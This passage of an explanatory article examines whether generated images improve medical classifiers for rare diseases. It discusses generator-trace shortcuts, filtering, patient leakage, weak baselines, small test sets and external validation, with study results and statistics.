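How much realism matters also depends on the task. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a comparison of chest X-ray generators, found that generated images helped classification largely regardless of their realism, and helped most with rare findings. But for outlining organs or lesions, adding images from the less realistic generators to 3,000 real ones made the results substantially worse. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) reports that adjusting a generator to lower the Fréchet distance generally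 improved outlining. The tasks probably differ because an outline depends on exact edges, while a classifier may need only the rough shape of a finding.

Poor realism is no advantage in itself. Khan (2026), in *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?*, added GAN images with FIDs between 209 and 314 to a set of brain scans and found that errors moved between classes without a consistent gain.

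### Wrong labels

Suppose 20% of the 9,600 generated images in the running example show no disease. The training set then contains 1,920 healthy-looking images labelled as diseased, along with 9,800 real healthy ones. An ideal classifier would give a plainly healthy patient a score of 1,920 / (1,920 + 9,800), or 0.16, instead of nearly 0.

If the mislabelled images are a fair sample of healthy anatomy, the ideal ranking does not change, because the likelihood ratio L of an appearance becomes 0.8 × L + 0.2 among the generated images, which still rises with L. If they are not a fair sample, the ranking gets worse. For example, if the generator tends to leave out the lesion in images of elderly patients, the classifier will give healthy elderly patients higher scores.

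A real network may do worse than the ideal one. It can lower its loss by learning a feature that separates the 1,920 mislabelled images from the 9,800 real healthy ones, and the only consistent difference may be that a generator made the mislabelled images.

### The generator-trace shortcut

Generators leave traces in their images, such as regularities in fine texture, that a network can detect even when people see nothing wrong. When only the diseased class contains generated images, a trace becomes a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not a sign of the disease.

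In the running example, 9,600 of the 9,800 diseased images carry the trace, and none of the 9,800 healthy images do. A network that detects the trace can quickly score all the generated images near 1. Once their scores match their labels, those images have almost no further influence on training, which leaves the original problem of 200 real diseased images against 9,800 healthy ones. Images of real patients never carry the trace, so the classifier is no better at finding their disease than before, although its training accuracy looks excellent.

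In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish ultrasound images showing two heart chambers from those showing four, using 400 images of each. In the extreme case, where all the two-chamber images were real and all the four-chamber images were generated, the network recognised real two-chamber images and generated four-chamber images well, but its accuracy on real four-chamber images was close to zero. Swapping the real and generated classes reversed the pattern. When each class was about half real and half generated, accuracy was steady on all four kinds of image. In the same experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy declined more gradually, perhaps because digits are easier to tell apart and the network relied less on whether an image was real or generated.

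An experiment with rare diseases would usually be less extreme, because the training set keeps its real diseased images. But a test set that included generated images would hide the problem completely, which is another reason to test only on images from real patients.

One remedy is to generate healthy images too. The table shows how much the trace then reveals about the label.

| Training set | Diseased share among generated images | Diseased share among real images |
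|---|---|---|
| 9,800 healthy and 200 diseased real images, 9,600 generated diseased | 100% | 2% |
| The same, with 9,600 generated healthy images added | 50% | 2% |
| The same again, with each real diseased image shown 49 times | 50% | 50% |

When both classes contain generated images, the network has to learn the disease to sort those images correctly. The trace left by the generator is still informative, because a generated image is far more likely to be diseased than a real one. A network that uses the trace will keep its scores for real patients low. The trace is uninformative only when the share of diseased images is the same among generated and real images. If that share stays at 2% among the real images, matching it in the generated images would leave the class balance unchanged. Oversampling the real diseased images solves this by raising their share to match that of the generated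 images.

The other remedy is to pretrain on generated images and fine-tune on real ones, so that the network never sees both kinds together. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) did this with a balanced generated set. It used photographs of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of each class had the same type of background, such as small dogs indoors. The rare combinations, such as small dogs outdoors, stand in for the rare disease. The table gives accuracy on real photographs for the worst combination of animal and background, and averaged over all combinations.

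| Training | Worst combination | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real images mixed with generated ones that fill the gaps | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real images mixed with a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real images first, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated images first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Fine-tuning on real images last gave the best result for the rare combinations, 13 percentage points above the reverse order, while the averages were nearly equal. Mixing in a balanced generated set did poorly here, consistent with the second row of the previous table. Adding methods such as resampling to even out the groups raised its accuracy on the worst combination from 52.6% to 69.0% across all three of the study's datasets. The generator had already seen huge numbers of dogs and birds, so the size of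 these gains is weak evidence of what to expect for a disease it has rarely seen.

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports a similar result in medical imaging. When a classifier was trained on 500 real and 40,000 generated image slices together, the real slices were too few to correct the generator's errors. Training on the generated slices first, then on the real ones with updates a tenth of the size, worked better.

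Developers can also test for traces of image generation. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) trained a network to tell 2,500 real images from 2,500 generated ones, using only images of healthy patients so that the network could not rely on signs of disease. An AUROC near 0.5 means that this network could not tell the two sets apart, though a different network might.

### Filtering the generated images

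Filtering means generating more images than needed and keeping the best, which doctors can pick by eye. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* describes a study by Nagi and colleagues in which paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each generated image. Training with the approved images worked better than training on real images alone or adding the whole unfiltered set.

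Reviewing thousands of images takes a lot of expert time. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had a dermatologist write a checklist for each skin disease, describing the location, type, shape, colour and texture of its lesions. They used GPT-4o, a general AI model that can read images, to check generated images against the lists, and adjusted the generator based on its answers. Adding the resulting images raised accuracy on 20 skin diseases by 9 percentage points, and by 14 when real images were scarce.

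It takes less work to have a classifier trained on real images score the generated ones, but this can favour the wrong images. In *Generative Quantum Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Detection using Augmented Datasets* (2026), the classifier gave real malignant images an average score of 0.365, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The 229 generated images averaged 0.514, with a standard deviation of 0.007. A filter that required a score of 0.5 would have accepted nearly all the generated images and rejected most of the real ones. The generated images were also so alike that the classifier could not have learned much from them.

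Selecting the images with the most typical features has a similar weakness. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026), this method did not reliably pick the brain scans that helped the classifier.

### A worked case: grading diabetic eye disease

Zhang, Heinke and colleagues, in *Class-Conditioned Image Synthesis with Diffusion for Imbalanced Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (MICCAI 2025), discarded generated images that grading networks scored either too low or too high. Diabetic retinopathy has five grades, and their 6,260 training photographs included only 315 mild and 118 severe cases. They adapted Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth and LoRA to generate images, then used several existing grading networks to estimate the probability that each image showed the requested grade. They kept images with an average probability between 0.7 and 0.9, reasoning that an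 image with a near-perfect score adds little new. A lower score suggests a wrong label, and some rejected images requested as severe did look more like the next grade, with newly grown blood vessels and bleeding.

They also trained the generator further on its own images that had passed the filter. At the largest setting they describe, they added 2,000 generated images each to the mild and severe grades. The table shows results for three types of network on 3,759 real test photographs.

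| Training data | Balanced accuracy, VGG-16 | Balanced accuracy, Inception-v3 | Balanced accuracy, DenseNet-121 | Plain accuracy, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 66.8% | 66.0% | 62.1% | 83.7% |
| Real images, oversampled | 68.8% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 79.1% |
| Generated images added, no filter | 71.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% | 77.0% |
| Generated images added, filtered | 73.8% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 77.9% |
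| Refined generator, no filter | 74.2% | 72.0% | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| Refined generator, filtered | 73.8% | 70.4% | 69.2% | 76.8% |

For VGG-16, oversampling accounts for about 2 of the 7.4 points gained, unfiltered generated images for another 2.6, and filtering for 2.4. Filtering helped all three networks by about the same amount, so it probably had a real effect. After the generator was refined, filtering its output made all three results slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that some images outside the 0.7 to 0.9 range are useful.

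The test set had only 71 severe cases, so each one changes balanced accuracy by 0.28 points. Plain accuracy fell by 8.7 points, which is about 325 more photographs graded wrongly, mainly because the classifier did worse on moderate cases. The study reports no measure of ranking and does not tune the decision rule for each classifier, so part of the gain may come simply from predicting the rare grades more often.

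The MICCAI reviewers raised several of these points in their published reviews. One objected that two of the three reported measures had fallen, and still recommended rejection after the authors replied. Another asked what the loss on moderate cases would mean in the clinic. The authors answered that the earlier classifiers had looked good on moderate cases partly because they assigned mild and severe cases to that grade.

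A third reviewer warned that classifiers used as filters could pass on their own biases. The objection is serious because the scoring networks came from the same family as the classifier under test, and that family was weak on the two grades being supplemented with generated images. The authors replied that they had used several networks, and suggested using human reviewers where the classifiers perform poorly. Asked about the choice of 0.7 to 0.9, they reported that nine ranges gave an average balanced accuracy of 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the exact limits hardly matter.

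Their reply also reports that adding real photographs from another public collection gave 71.4% without the filter and 73.6% with it, nearly the same as adding generated images. Because the filter helped with real photographs too, it does more than catch a generator's mistakes. The comparison also suggests that a developer with access to such a collection could have got most of the gain without generating anything.

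## Measured effects on patients from the same source

Researchers usually test generated images by training a classifier on some patients and testing it on others from the same source. Most published results of this kind are positive. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers divided patients between training and testing, what they compared the generated images with, and how many diseased patients they tested.

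### The typical published gain

The broadest summary so far is a review by Folguera-Profitós and colleagues, published in *JMIR AI* in October 2026. It covers 160 peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to September 2025. The reviewers calculated the median change in each measure between models trained on real images alone and models trained on both real and generated images.

| Measure | Median change after adding generated images |
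|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| F1 | +5.5% |
| Recall | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUPRC | +4.1% |
| AUROC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |

These are relative changes, so a recall of 60% that improves by 5.3% becomes 63.2%, not 65.3%. In a test set with 20 diseased patients, that gain is less than one additional patient detected.

The medians show that modest gains are common in published results, but not what caused them. The baseline is real images alone, so each gain includes any improvement that oversampling or a lower threshold would have achieved. The higher AUROC suggests that the ranking often improved, but changing the class balance can improve the ranking without any new images.

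The medians for recall and precision come from different sets of results. The studies reported recall for 88 combinations of study and task but precision for only 57, and a study that gained recall and lost precision may have reported only recall. This weakens the evidence that the rise in both medians reflects more than a lower threshold, which usually raises recall and reduces precision.

Each comparison also counts equally, whether the test set had 50 images or 5,000, and a study that tried several datasets or classifiers counts several times. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues could not weight the results by their reliability, because more than 80% of the studies left out the sample size or the measure of variation needed to do so. They did not limit the review to studies that supplemented a rare class. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and the review excluded preprints and conference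 papers.

The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be low in 60 studies (38%), moderate in 67 and high in 33. Statistical reporting was the weakest area, with 79 studies rated as a high concern. These ratings are rough, because the two reviewers initially agreed on only 55% of them and had to write their own criteria without a standard tool.

### Gains in the rarest classes

An average can hide large differences between diseases, so the table gives recall for each of the eight classes in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images. Jiang and colleagues generated new images by repainting the lesions in skin photographs. They made enough to bring every class up to the size of the largest, then filtered out those that looked unlike their class. The recall figures are averages over five rounds of testing.

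| Lesion | Real images | Real images only | Generated images added | Generated images added, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 12,875 | 75.3% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 69.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 79.2% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 52.7% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 60.4% | 70.9% | 72.4% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 56.1% | 77.2% | 74.5% |
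| Vascular lesion | 253 | 87.6% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 61.1% | 89.7% | 88.0% |

Jiang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 28% on the smallest class, dermatofibroma. This is a rise of 28.6 percentage points without filtering, or about 68 more of the 239 lesions recognised, and 26.9 points with filtering. Rare classes are not always hard to recognise, since the classifier already recognised 88% of vascular lesions, which are almost as rare.

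The result for moles is the best evidence that the classifier did more than shift its predictions towards the rare classes. Moles were the largest class and received no generated images. If the classifier had only become more likely to predict the other seven classes, it should have recognised fewer moles, but it recognised slightly more.

Jiang and colleagues do not report precision, but it can be estimated from their average recall (balanced accuracy) and F1. With filtered images, balanced accuracy rose from 67.7% to 80.2% and average F1 from 0.700 to 0.780. For a single class with these values, precision would have risen from about 72% to 76%. With unfiltered images, the same calculation gives about 72% before and after. Precision for dermatofibroma could still have fallen, because a few dozen moles misread as dermatofibroma would be enough to lower it.

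The rarest disease does not always gain the most. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* added generated faces to the training data for ten genetic disorders and tested on 558 photographs of patients not seen in training. A network that uses both photographs and clinical notes improved on seven disorders and got worse on three. The largest gain, 16 points, was for KBG syndrome, which had 125 real training images. The rarest disorder, with 41 training images, gained 5.3 points, equivalent to one more correct result among its 19 test images.

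### Two studies without a gain

Benito-Del-Valle, Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Is Synthetic Image Augmentation Useful for Imbalanced Classification Problems?*, found no benefit from synthetic images when the minority class was much larger. They entered MIDOG 2025, a competition on recognising dividing cells in microscope images of tumours. The task was to distinguish abnormally dividing cells, which are linked to more aggressive cancers, from normally dividing ones. The training data had 1,748 abnormal and 10,191 normal cells.

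One study first trained its diffusion model on outside data, about 56,000 unlabelled images of dividing cells from dog tumours, then adapted it to the labelled cells. Adding 7,667 generated abnormal cells made the two classes nearly equal in size. In five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, AUROC fell from 94.6% to 94.4% for one network and from 94.8% to 94.4% for another.

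Benito-Del-Valle and colleagues point out that these differences are smaller than the variation between folds. But both versions of each network used the same five folds, so the results can be compared fold by fold. Training on real cells alone gave the higher AUROC in nine of the ten pairs. Although the pairs are not independent, they suggest a small loss from adding generated images rather than no effect.

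The generated images brought no gain even though a possible data leak should have helped them, which makes the result more convincing. The five generators produced 20,000 abnormal cells in total, or 4,000 each if split equally. But 7,667 were added in each fold, so some of them probably came from generators that had trained on the cells used for testing.

The competition also offered a preliminary test on other tumour types. The published percentages correspond to 71 abnormal and 289 normal cells, so precision can be calculated.

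| Network and training data | Abnormal cells found (of 71) | False alarms (of 289) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, real | 63 | 33 | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| ConvNeXt, real and generated | 62 | 31 | 87.3% | 66.7% |
| Lunit, real | 61 | 39 | 85.9% | 61.0% |
| Lunit, real and generated | 63 | 34 | 88.7% | 64.9% |

The changes amount to one or two abnormal cells and a few false alarms. The classifiers already had about 1,700 real abnormal cells and an AUROC near 95%, so more examples probably could not help much. Sagers and colleagues likewise found no significant gain once they had 228 real photographs of each skin disease.

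Generated images are not guaranteed to help when real data is scarce. In *Synthetic data augmentation for CT-based emphysema subtype classification*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) used 168 small patches of lung scans from only 39 people. The patches showed normal tissue (59), emphysema in the centre of the lung's small units (50) or emphysema near the lung's outer edge (59). They added generated patches in the same proportions, so any gain had to come from the content of the images rather than from a change in class balance.

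The patients were divided at random ten times, and three types of generator were retrained on each training group. Without extra images, balanced accuracy averaged 52.2%, compared with 33% for guessing. The best of 12 settings, which added one GAN image per real one, reached 54.8%, and no setting raised AUROC above its baseline of 0.676. Adding rotated and flipped copies of the real patches did not help significantly either.

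The GAN images raised recall for the hardest class, central emphysema, from 25.7% to 38.5%. Over ten splits, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the images had no effect) was 0.074 before correction for the 13 comparisons made. The study could reliably detect only large effects, so it does not rule out a modest benefit.

### Classes with a handful of patients

The studies with the fewest patients report some of the most striking gains. In *Feasibility of improving vocal fold pathology image classification with synthetic images*, Khazrak, Zainaee and colleagues (2025) had 404 images of the vocal folds, each from a different video of a throat examination. Only four showed a granuloma, a benign growth. They trained a diffusion model on the collection, had speech specialists discard deformed images, such as those with three vocal folds, and kept 4,180 generated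 images. Of these, 541 showed granulomas, about 135 for each real one.

The classifiers were tested on real images that had also been used to train the generator. One classifier trained only on generated images and was tested on all 404 originals. Others also trained on a tenth or half of the originals and were tested on the rest. If a generated granuloma closely copied one of the four original granuloma images, the classifier would therefore have trained on a near copy of a test image. When half of the originals were used for training, only about two granulomas were left for testing.

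The best classifier distinguished seven abnormalities with 83% accuracy, but the results tables give no baseline figures to compare this with. Khazrak and colleagues write that the network failed to learn from the original images alone. The network had already been trained on ordinary pictures, so this failure may be due as much to an unsuitable training set-up as to a lack of data.

On the simpler question of whether a vocal fold is abnormal, one of their classifiers had an accuracy of 71%, a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 28%. These figures are inconsistent if sensitivity means recall on the abnormal images, because with 247 abnormal and 157 normal images, that recall and specificity would give an accuracy of only 54%. The reported sensitivity is probably an average over both classes. In that case, the accuracy and specificity imply that the classifier flagged about 98% of the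 abnormal images and 72% of the normal ones. Its precision would be about 68%, compared with 61% for calling every image abnormal.

dos Santos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology-informed Generative Adversarial Network Augmentation Improves Classification of Peripheral Nerve Sheath Tumors*, took much more care over separating patients. They had microscope slides from 30 patients with one of three tumours of the tissue around nerves, and cut them into 186,281 small patches. All patches from one patient stayed in the same group. The hardest tumour to recognise was perineurioma, with seven patients.

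A GAN trained on pairs of patches from two training patients with the same fibrous form of perineurioma generated 11,542 patches, which were added to the training set. The table gives results for real test patches.

| Tumour | Patients in training, validation and test | Precision, real only | Precision, generated added | Recall, real only | Recall, generated added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurofibroma | 4, 3, 2 | 51.5% | 59.0% | 97% | 99% |
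| Perineurioma | 5, 1, 1 | 96.0% | 100% | 34% | 51% |
| Schwannoma | 5, 5, 4 | 90.7% | 86.5% | 75% | 75% |

Recall for perineurioma rose by 17 points with no loss of precision, so the gain came from more than a lower threshold for this tumour. All three training setups already sampled the classes evenly, which makes the baseline stronger than in most studies.

But all 2,821 perineurioma patches in the test set came from one patient, so the gain means the classifier correctly labelled about 480 more patches of a single tumour. Another patient's tumour might have shown no gain or a larger one. A second set of generated patches, made by pairing the fibrous form with a form that grows inside the nerve, gave 47%, but one test patient is too few to tell which set is better.

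dos Santos and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals, because treating patches from one patient as independent would make the results look far too certain. They call the study a pilot.

### When the same patients appear in training and testing

Many studies do not separate patients as strictly. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* reports on networks trained to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people using single slices of brain scans. Splitting the slices at random, which put slices from the same person in both the training and test sets, raised accuracy by 25 to 55 percentage points compared with splitting them by person.

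They then gave every person a random label, so that there was nothing about disease to learn. With slices divided at random between the training and test sets, the networks still reached 95% accuracy, because they had learned to recognise individual brains and each person's test slices carried the same label as that person's training slices. When the investigators divided the data by person instead, accuracy fell to 50%, the level expected by chance.

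For cross-sectional scans of the retina, *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) compared splits by image with splits by patient or scan. Splitting by image raised a correlation between predictions and true labels (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) by 0.07 to 0.43, depending on the dataset.

Public collections make it easy to put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a widely used set of brain tumour scans with 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. In a test set drawn partly from this collection, 201 images could be traced to a patient, and for 192 of them the training set contained another slice from the same patient.

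A random split of retinal photographs can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set, as *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) points out. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray classifiers, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient.

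Having the same patients in the training and test sets inflates the results with and without generated images, but not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose a patient with a rare tumour has ten slices in the training set and three in the test set. A generator trained on the ten slices can produce hundreds of correctly labelled images of that patient's brain. A classifier trained on them gets better at recognising this patient, and its recall rises even if it learns nothing about the tumour. Overlap can also hide a real benefit if the classifier trained without generated images already scores close to 100%.

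Jiang and colleagues' results may include some of this effect. They do not mention splitting the data by patient, and collections of skin photographs often hold several pictures of one lesion. Their generator keeps the skin around the lesion, so if the test set included another photograph of a patient whose image was used for generation, the classifier would have trained on many images of that patient's skin.

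### When the generator has seen the test patients

Test patients' data can also leak into training through the generator, which is easy to overlook when researchers take generated images from an existing library. The generated faces in the facial study came from a public database and were made by a GAN that the same research group had trained earlier on patient photographs.

The investigators found no exact duplicates between the 1,727 generated faces and the 558 test photographs. They also used features from a face-recognition network to measure how similar each generated face was to the closest test photograph. The median similarity was 0.591, compared with 0.670 between real training photographs and test photographs of different patients. This is reassuring, since copies of test patients would have scored higher. But the investigators acknowledge that it does not rule out that the GAN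 trained on the test patients. It may have learned general features of their faces without reproducing any one of them.

Retraining the generator for every train-test split removes the doubt about whether it learned from test images. Dietrich and McShannon did this for ten splits with three types of generator, which was practical with patches of 61 by 61 pixels. For a large diffusion model, training a small add-on such as LoRA for each split takes less computation and also removes the doubt, provided the original model never trained on the hospital's images.

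### Weak baselines

A weak baseline can account for much of an apparent gain. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was a single network trained on real images without other augmentation. They did not test it with oversampling or a tuned decision rule. These omissions matter because balancing the classes can do little more than shift the network's scores. Flips and colour changes alone might have closed part of the gap for the 239 dermatofibromas.

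In their study, images from DreamBooth raised balanced accuracy from 67.7% to 74.0%, and images from their own method raised it to 80.2%. About half of the gain therefore came from adding a standard kind of generated image rather than from their method, and oversampling might have achieved some of that half.

The paper also lists results for earlier methods that did not use generated images, but these are hard to compare with its own. Under the paper's definitions, balanced accuracy and average sensitivity should be equal, and they are in its own results. For one earlier method, an ensemble that combines several networks, it lists a balanced accuracy of 75.7% and an average sensitivity of 69.3%, so these figures probably come from different calculations or different test sets.

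The facial study has a stronger baseline because its image-only network already used class weights. Adding generated faces raised accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%. Without class weights, the average gain was also 1.02 points, so it did not depend on them. But with three training runs, the gain varied by 1.5 points from run to run with weights and by 1.7 without, so it could be due to chance.

Their second network, which also reads clinical notes, gained more, from 68.8% to 74.3%. It trained for ten passes over the data both with and without the generated faces, which made each pass 67% longer. Part of the gain may therefore come from longer training. The investigators also note that only the real photographs came with clinical text, which makes the cause harder to identify.

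Choosing settings on the test data also inflates results. The facial study kept the version of each network that scored best on the 558 test photographs, then reported its score on the same photographs. This raises every network's reported score, including the baseline's. The bias is worse when researchers try many generators and amounts of generated images and compare only the best result with a single baseline. Suppose none of 12 settings helps, and chance moves each result by about two percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best of the 12 will still score about three points above the baseline on average.

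### Too few diseased test patients

Suppose a test set contains 20 patients with the disease. The original classifier finds 14 of them and the classifier trained with generated images finds 16, so recall rises from 70% to 80%. A difference of two patients is weak evidence that the second classifier is better.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall. If researchers repeated the test on many new groups of patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A common formula for proportions, the Wilson interval, is

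(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of diseased patients and z is 1.96. If a classifier detects 14 of 20 diseased patients, the interval for its true recall runs from 48% to 85%. If it detects 16 of 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%, which mostly overlaps the first.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, explain that a confidence interval typically narrows with the square root of the number of test cases. Halving the interval on recall therefore takes about four times as many diseased patients, and adding healthy patients does not narrow it. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals for AI medical devices, but research papers often omit them.

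Both classifiers were tested on the same 20 patients, so it is better to compare them on the patients where they disagree than to check whether their confidence intervals overlap. McNemar's test does this by assuming that, if the classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. If the new classifier found two patients whom the old one missed, and missed none whom the old one found, the probability of both disagreements favouring the same classifier by chance is 0.5. The result is therefore little evidence of an improvement.

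Dimou, Alexandrou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning prediction of chemo-immunotherapy response using tumor perfusion ultrasound images*, predicted from an ultrasound image whether a mouse's tumour would shrink, stay stable or grow. Adding diffusion-generated images raised recall for stable tumours from 61.5% (8 of 13) to 76.9% (10 of 13) and precision from 80% to 91%.

Across all 57 test mice, adding the generated images corrected three predictions and introduced no new errors. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. Even with no new errors, at least six corrections would have been needed for a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. Dimou and colleagues report this and note that the test has little power with so few disagreements.

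Small differences on small test sets are common throughout medical imaging. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 126 classification papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. The median test set had 500 images, and the median lead over the next best method was one percentage point of accuracy. Only 13% of the papers tested for statistical significance. The estimated probability that the leading method was not really better was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58% of them. Showing a one-point lead would take at least 4,000 test images.

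A study needs fewer diseased patients to detect a larger gain in recall, but still more than most studies have. Suppose 15% of all diseased patients are found only by the new classifier and 5% only by the old one, so recall rises by ten points. A study would need about 145 diseased test patients for an 80% chance of detecting this gain. If 2% of patients have the disease, that means testing about 7,250 people.

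André and colleagues treat uncertainty from the choice of test patients separately from variation between training runs, which depends on the training images and the random numbers used. In Dietrich and McShannon's experiment, the best setting gained 2.6 points on average, but the gain varied by about 5.5 points from one division of the patients to the next. If these gains follow a bell curve, a study that divided the patients only once would have had about a one in three chance of reporting a gain of more than five points, and about the same chance of reporting a loss.

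### A fair internal test

A fair test compares three classifiers with tuned thresholds, trained on real images, on oversampled real images, and on real and generated images. All three should use ordinary augmentation, the second and third should receive the same number of training updates, and the generator should be trained only on images from the training patients. A fourth classifier, trained on images from additional patients instead of generated images, shows how much new cases could help.

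A hospital studying a rare disease has no additional patients for the fourth classifier. It can instead take a more common disease, hide most of the cases, and compare generated replacements with the hidden ones. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* did this with cat photographs, hiding 900 of 1,000. It also trained three generators of each type on each of three selections of 100 photographs. One type's advantage over the other stayed between 5.1 and 5.6 points of balanced accuracy, so it did not depend on a lucky selection or training run.

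With 200 diseased patients, five-fold cross-validation uses each one for testing once and leaves 160 for training and validation in each fold. The developers have to adapt a new generator in each fold and use several random seeds. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends checking for overlap between patients, visits, sites and dates.

The developers can then compare the classifiers patient by patient at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the classifier trained with oversampling finds 140 of the 200 diseased patients and the one trained with generated images finds 156. If the second classifier finds 30 patients that the first misses, and misses 14 that the first finds, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If those counts are 60 and 44, the net gain is still 16 patients, but the p-value is about 0.14. A study therefore has to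 report both counts as well as the difference in recall.

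## Whether the gains carry over to other hospitals

Developers often want to use a classifier beyond the hospital whose images trained it. An external test measures how well the classifier performs on patients from a hospital or screening programme that supplied none of its labelled images. Researchers call the difference between the two sources of patients a *distribution shift*, and many papers label internal results "in-distribution" and external ones "out-of-distribution". Performance usually drops under a shift. In the studies so far, the gain from generated images has sometimes disappeared in external tests and has sometimes been larger there than in internal tests.

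### How hospitals differ and what a generator can imitate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared six public collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. People aged 80 or over make up 23% of the collection from Alicante and 1% of one from the National Institutes of Health near Washington. Patients under 18 make up 22% of the Hanoi collection. The images also differed significantly between sites.

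Hospitals differ in how common the disease is, which mainly affects precision and predicted probabilities. They also differ in equipment, patients, forms of the disease and labelling, and a generator can only reproduce the variation in its own training images.

| Difference | Example | What a generator trained at one hospital can imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and preparation | Two laboratories stain the same tissue in different shades | The shades in its own images, and little beyond them |
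| Patient mix | Black patients make up 16% of a Boston collection and 5% of one from Stanford | A different mix of the groups it has seen, based on however few patients each group had |
| Disease subtypes and severity | A specialist centre sees more advanced tumours | New proportions of the subtypes it has seen, but no unseen ones |
| Labelling rules | A physician reads every scan at one hospital, while a program extracts labels from written reports at another | Nothing, because its images follow the home hospital's rule |

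Training a generator on images from several hospitals makes it useful at more hospitals. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained one on microscope slides from three hospitals and conditioned it on both the diagnosis and the hospital. For each diagnosis, they then generated equal numbers of images for each hospital. Suppose hospital A supplies 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones, and hospital B supplies the rest. A's shade of stain is then four times as common among the diseased images. Doubling each group with generated images, split evenly between A and B, changes A's shares to 65% and 35%. The shade is then only about 1.9 times as common among the diseased images, so the classifier gains less by relying on it.

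A generator conditioned only on the diagnosis copies the links between findings in its training data. In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, about half of the X-rays with fluid inside the lungs also show fluid around them. The overlap is much smaller in ChestX-ray14, the collection from the National Institutes of Health. If developers use a generator trained on CheXpert to make images with the same combinations of findings as the real patients, the classifier can still use one kind of fluid as a sign of the other, and this will mislead it more often on the ChestX-ray14 images.

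### External to the generator or to the classifier

A paper may call a dataset external because the generator wasn't trained on it, even though the classifier was trained on part of it. *Boosting foundation models for rare eye disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with *EyeDiff*, a generator of eye images. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to 42,048 images from eight collections, covering more than 80 diseases, then evaluated the generator on 11 collections, nine of which they called external.

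For each collection, they further trained RETFound, a network already trained on retinal images, on that collection's own training images. They added generated images of every smaller class until it matched the largest, then tested on the same collection's test images. The collections were therefore "external" only to the generator. The experiment tests whether a generator trained elsewhere can help a hospital build its own classifier, but it doesn't test the classifier on images from an unfamiliar hospital. The table gives AUROC for the nine collections.

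| Collection | Real images only | Oversampled | Generated images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRiD (diabetic eye disease) | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| APTOS 2019 (diabetic eye disease) | 0.946 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| MESSIDOR-2 (diabetic eye disease) | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.879 |
| Glaucoma Fundus | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| PAPILA (glaucoma) | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.814 |
| JSIEC (39 eye conditions) | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
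| Retina (glaucoma, cataract and others) | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.892 |
| OCTID (cross-sectional retinal scans) | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| OphthalWeChat (common and rare diseases) | 0.613 | 0.650 | 0.663 |

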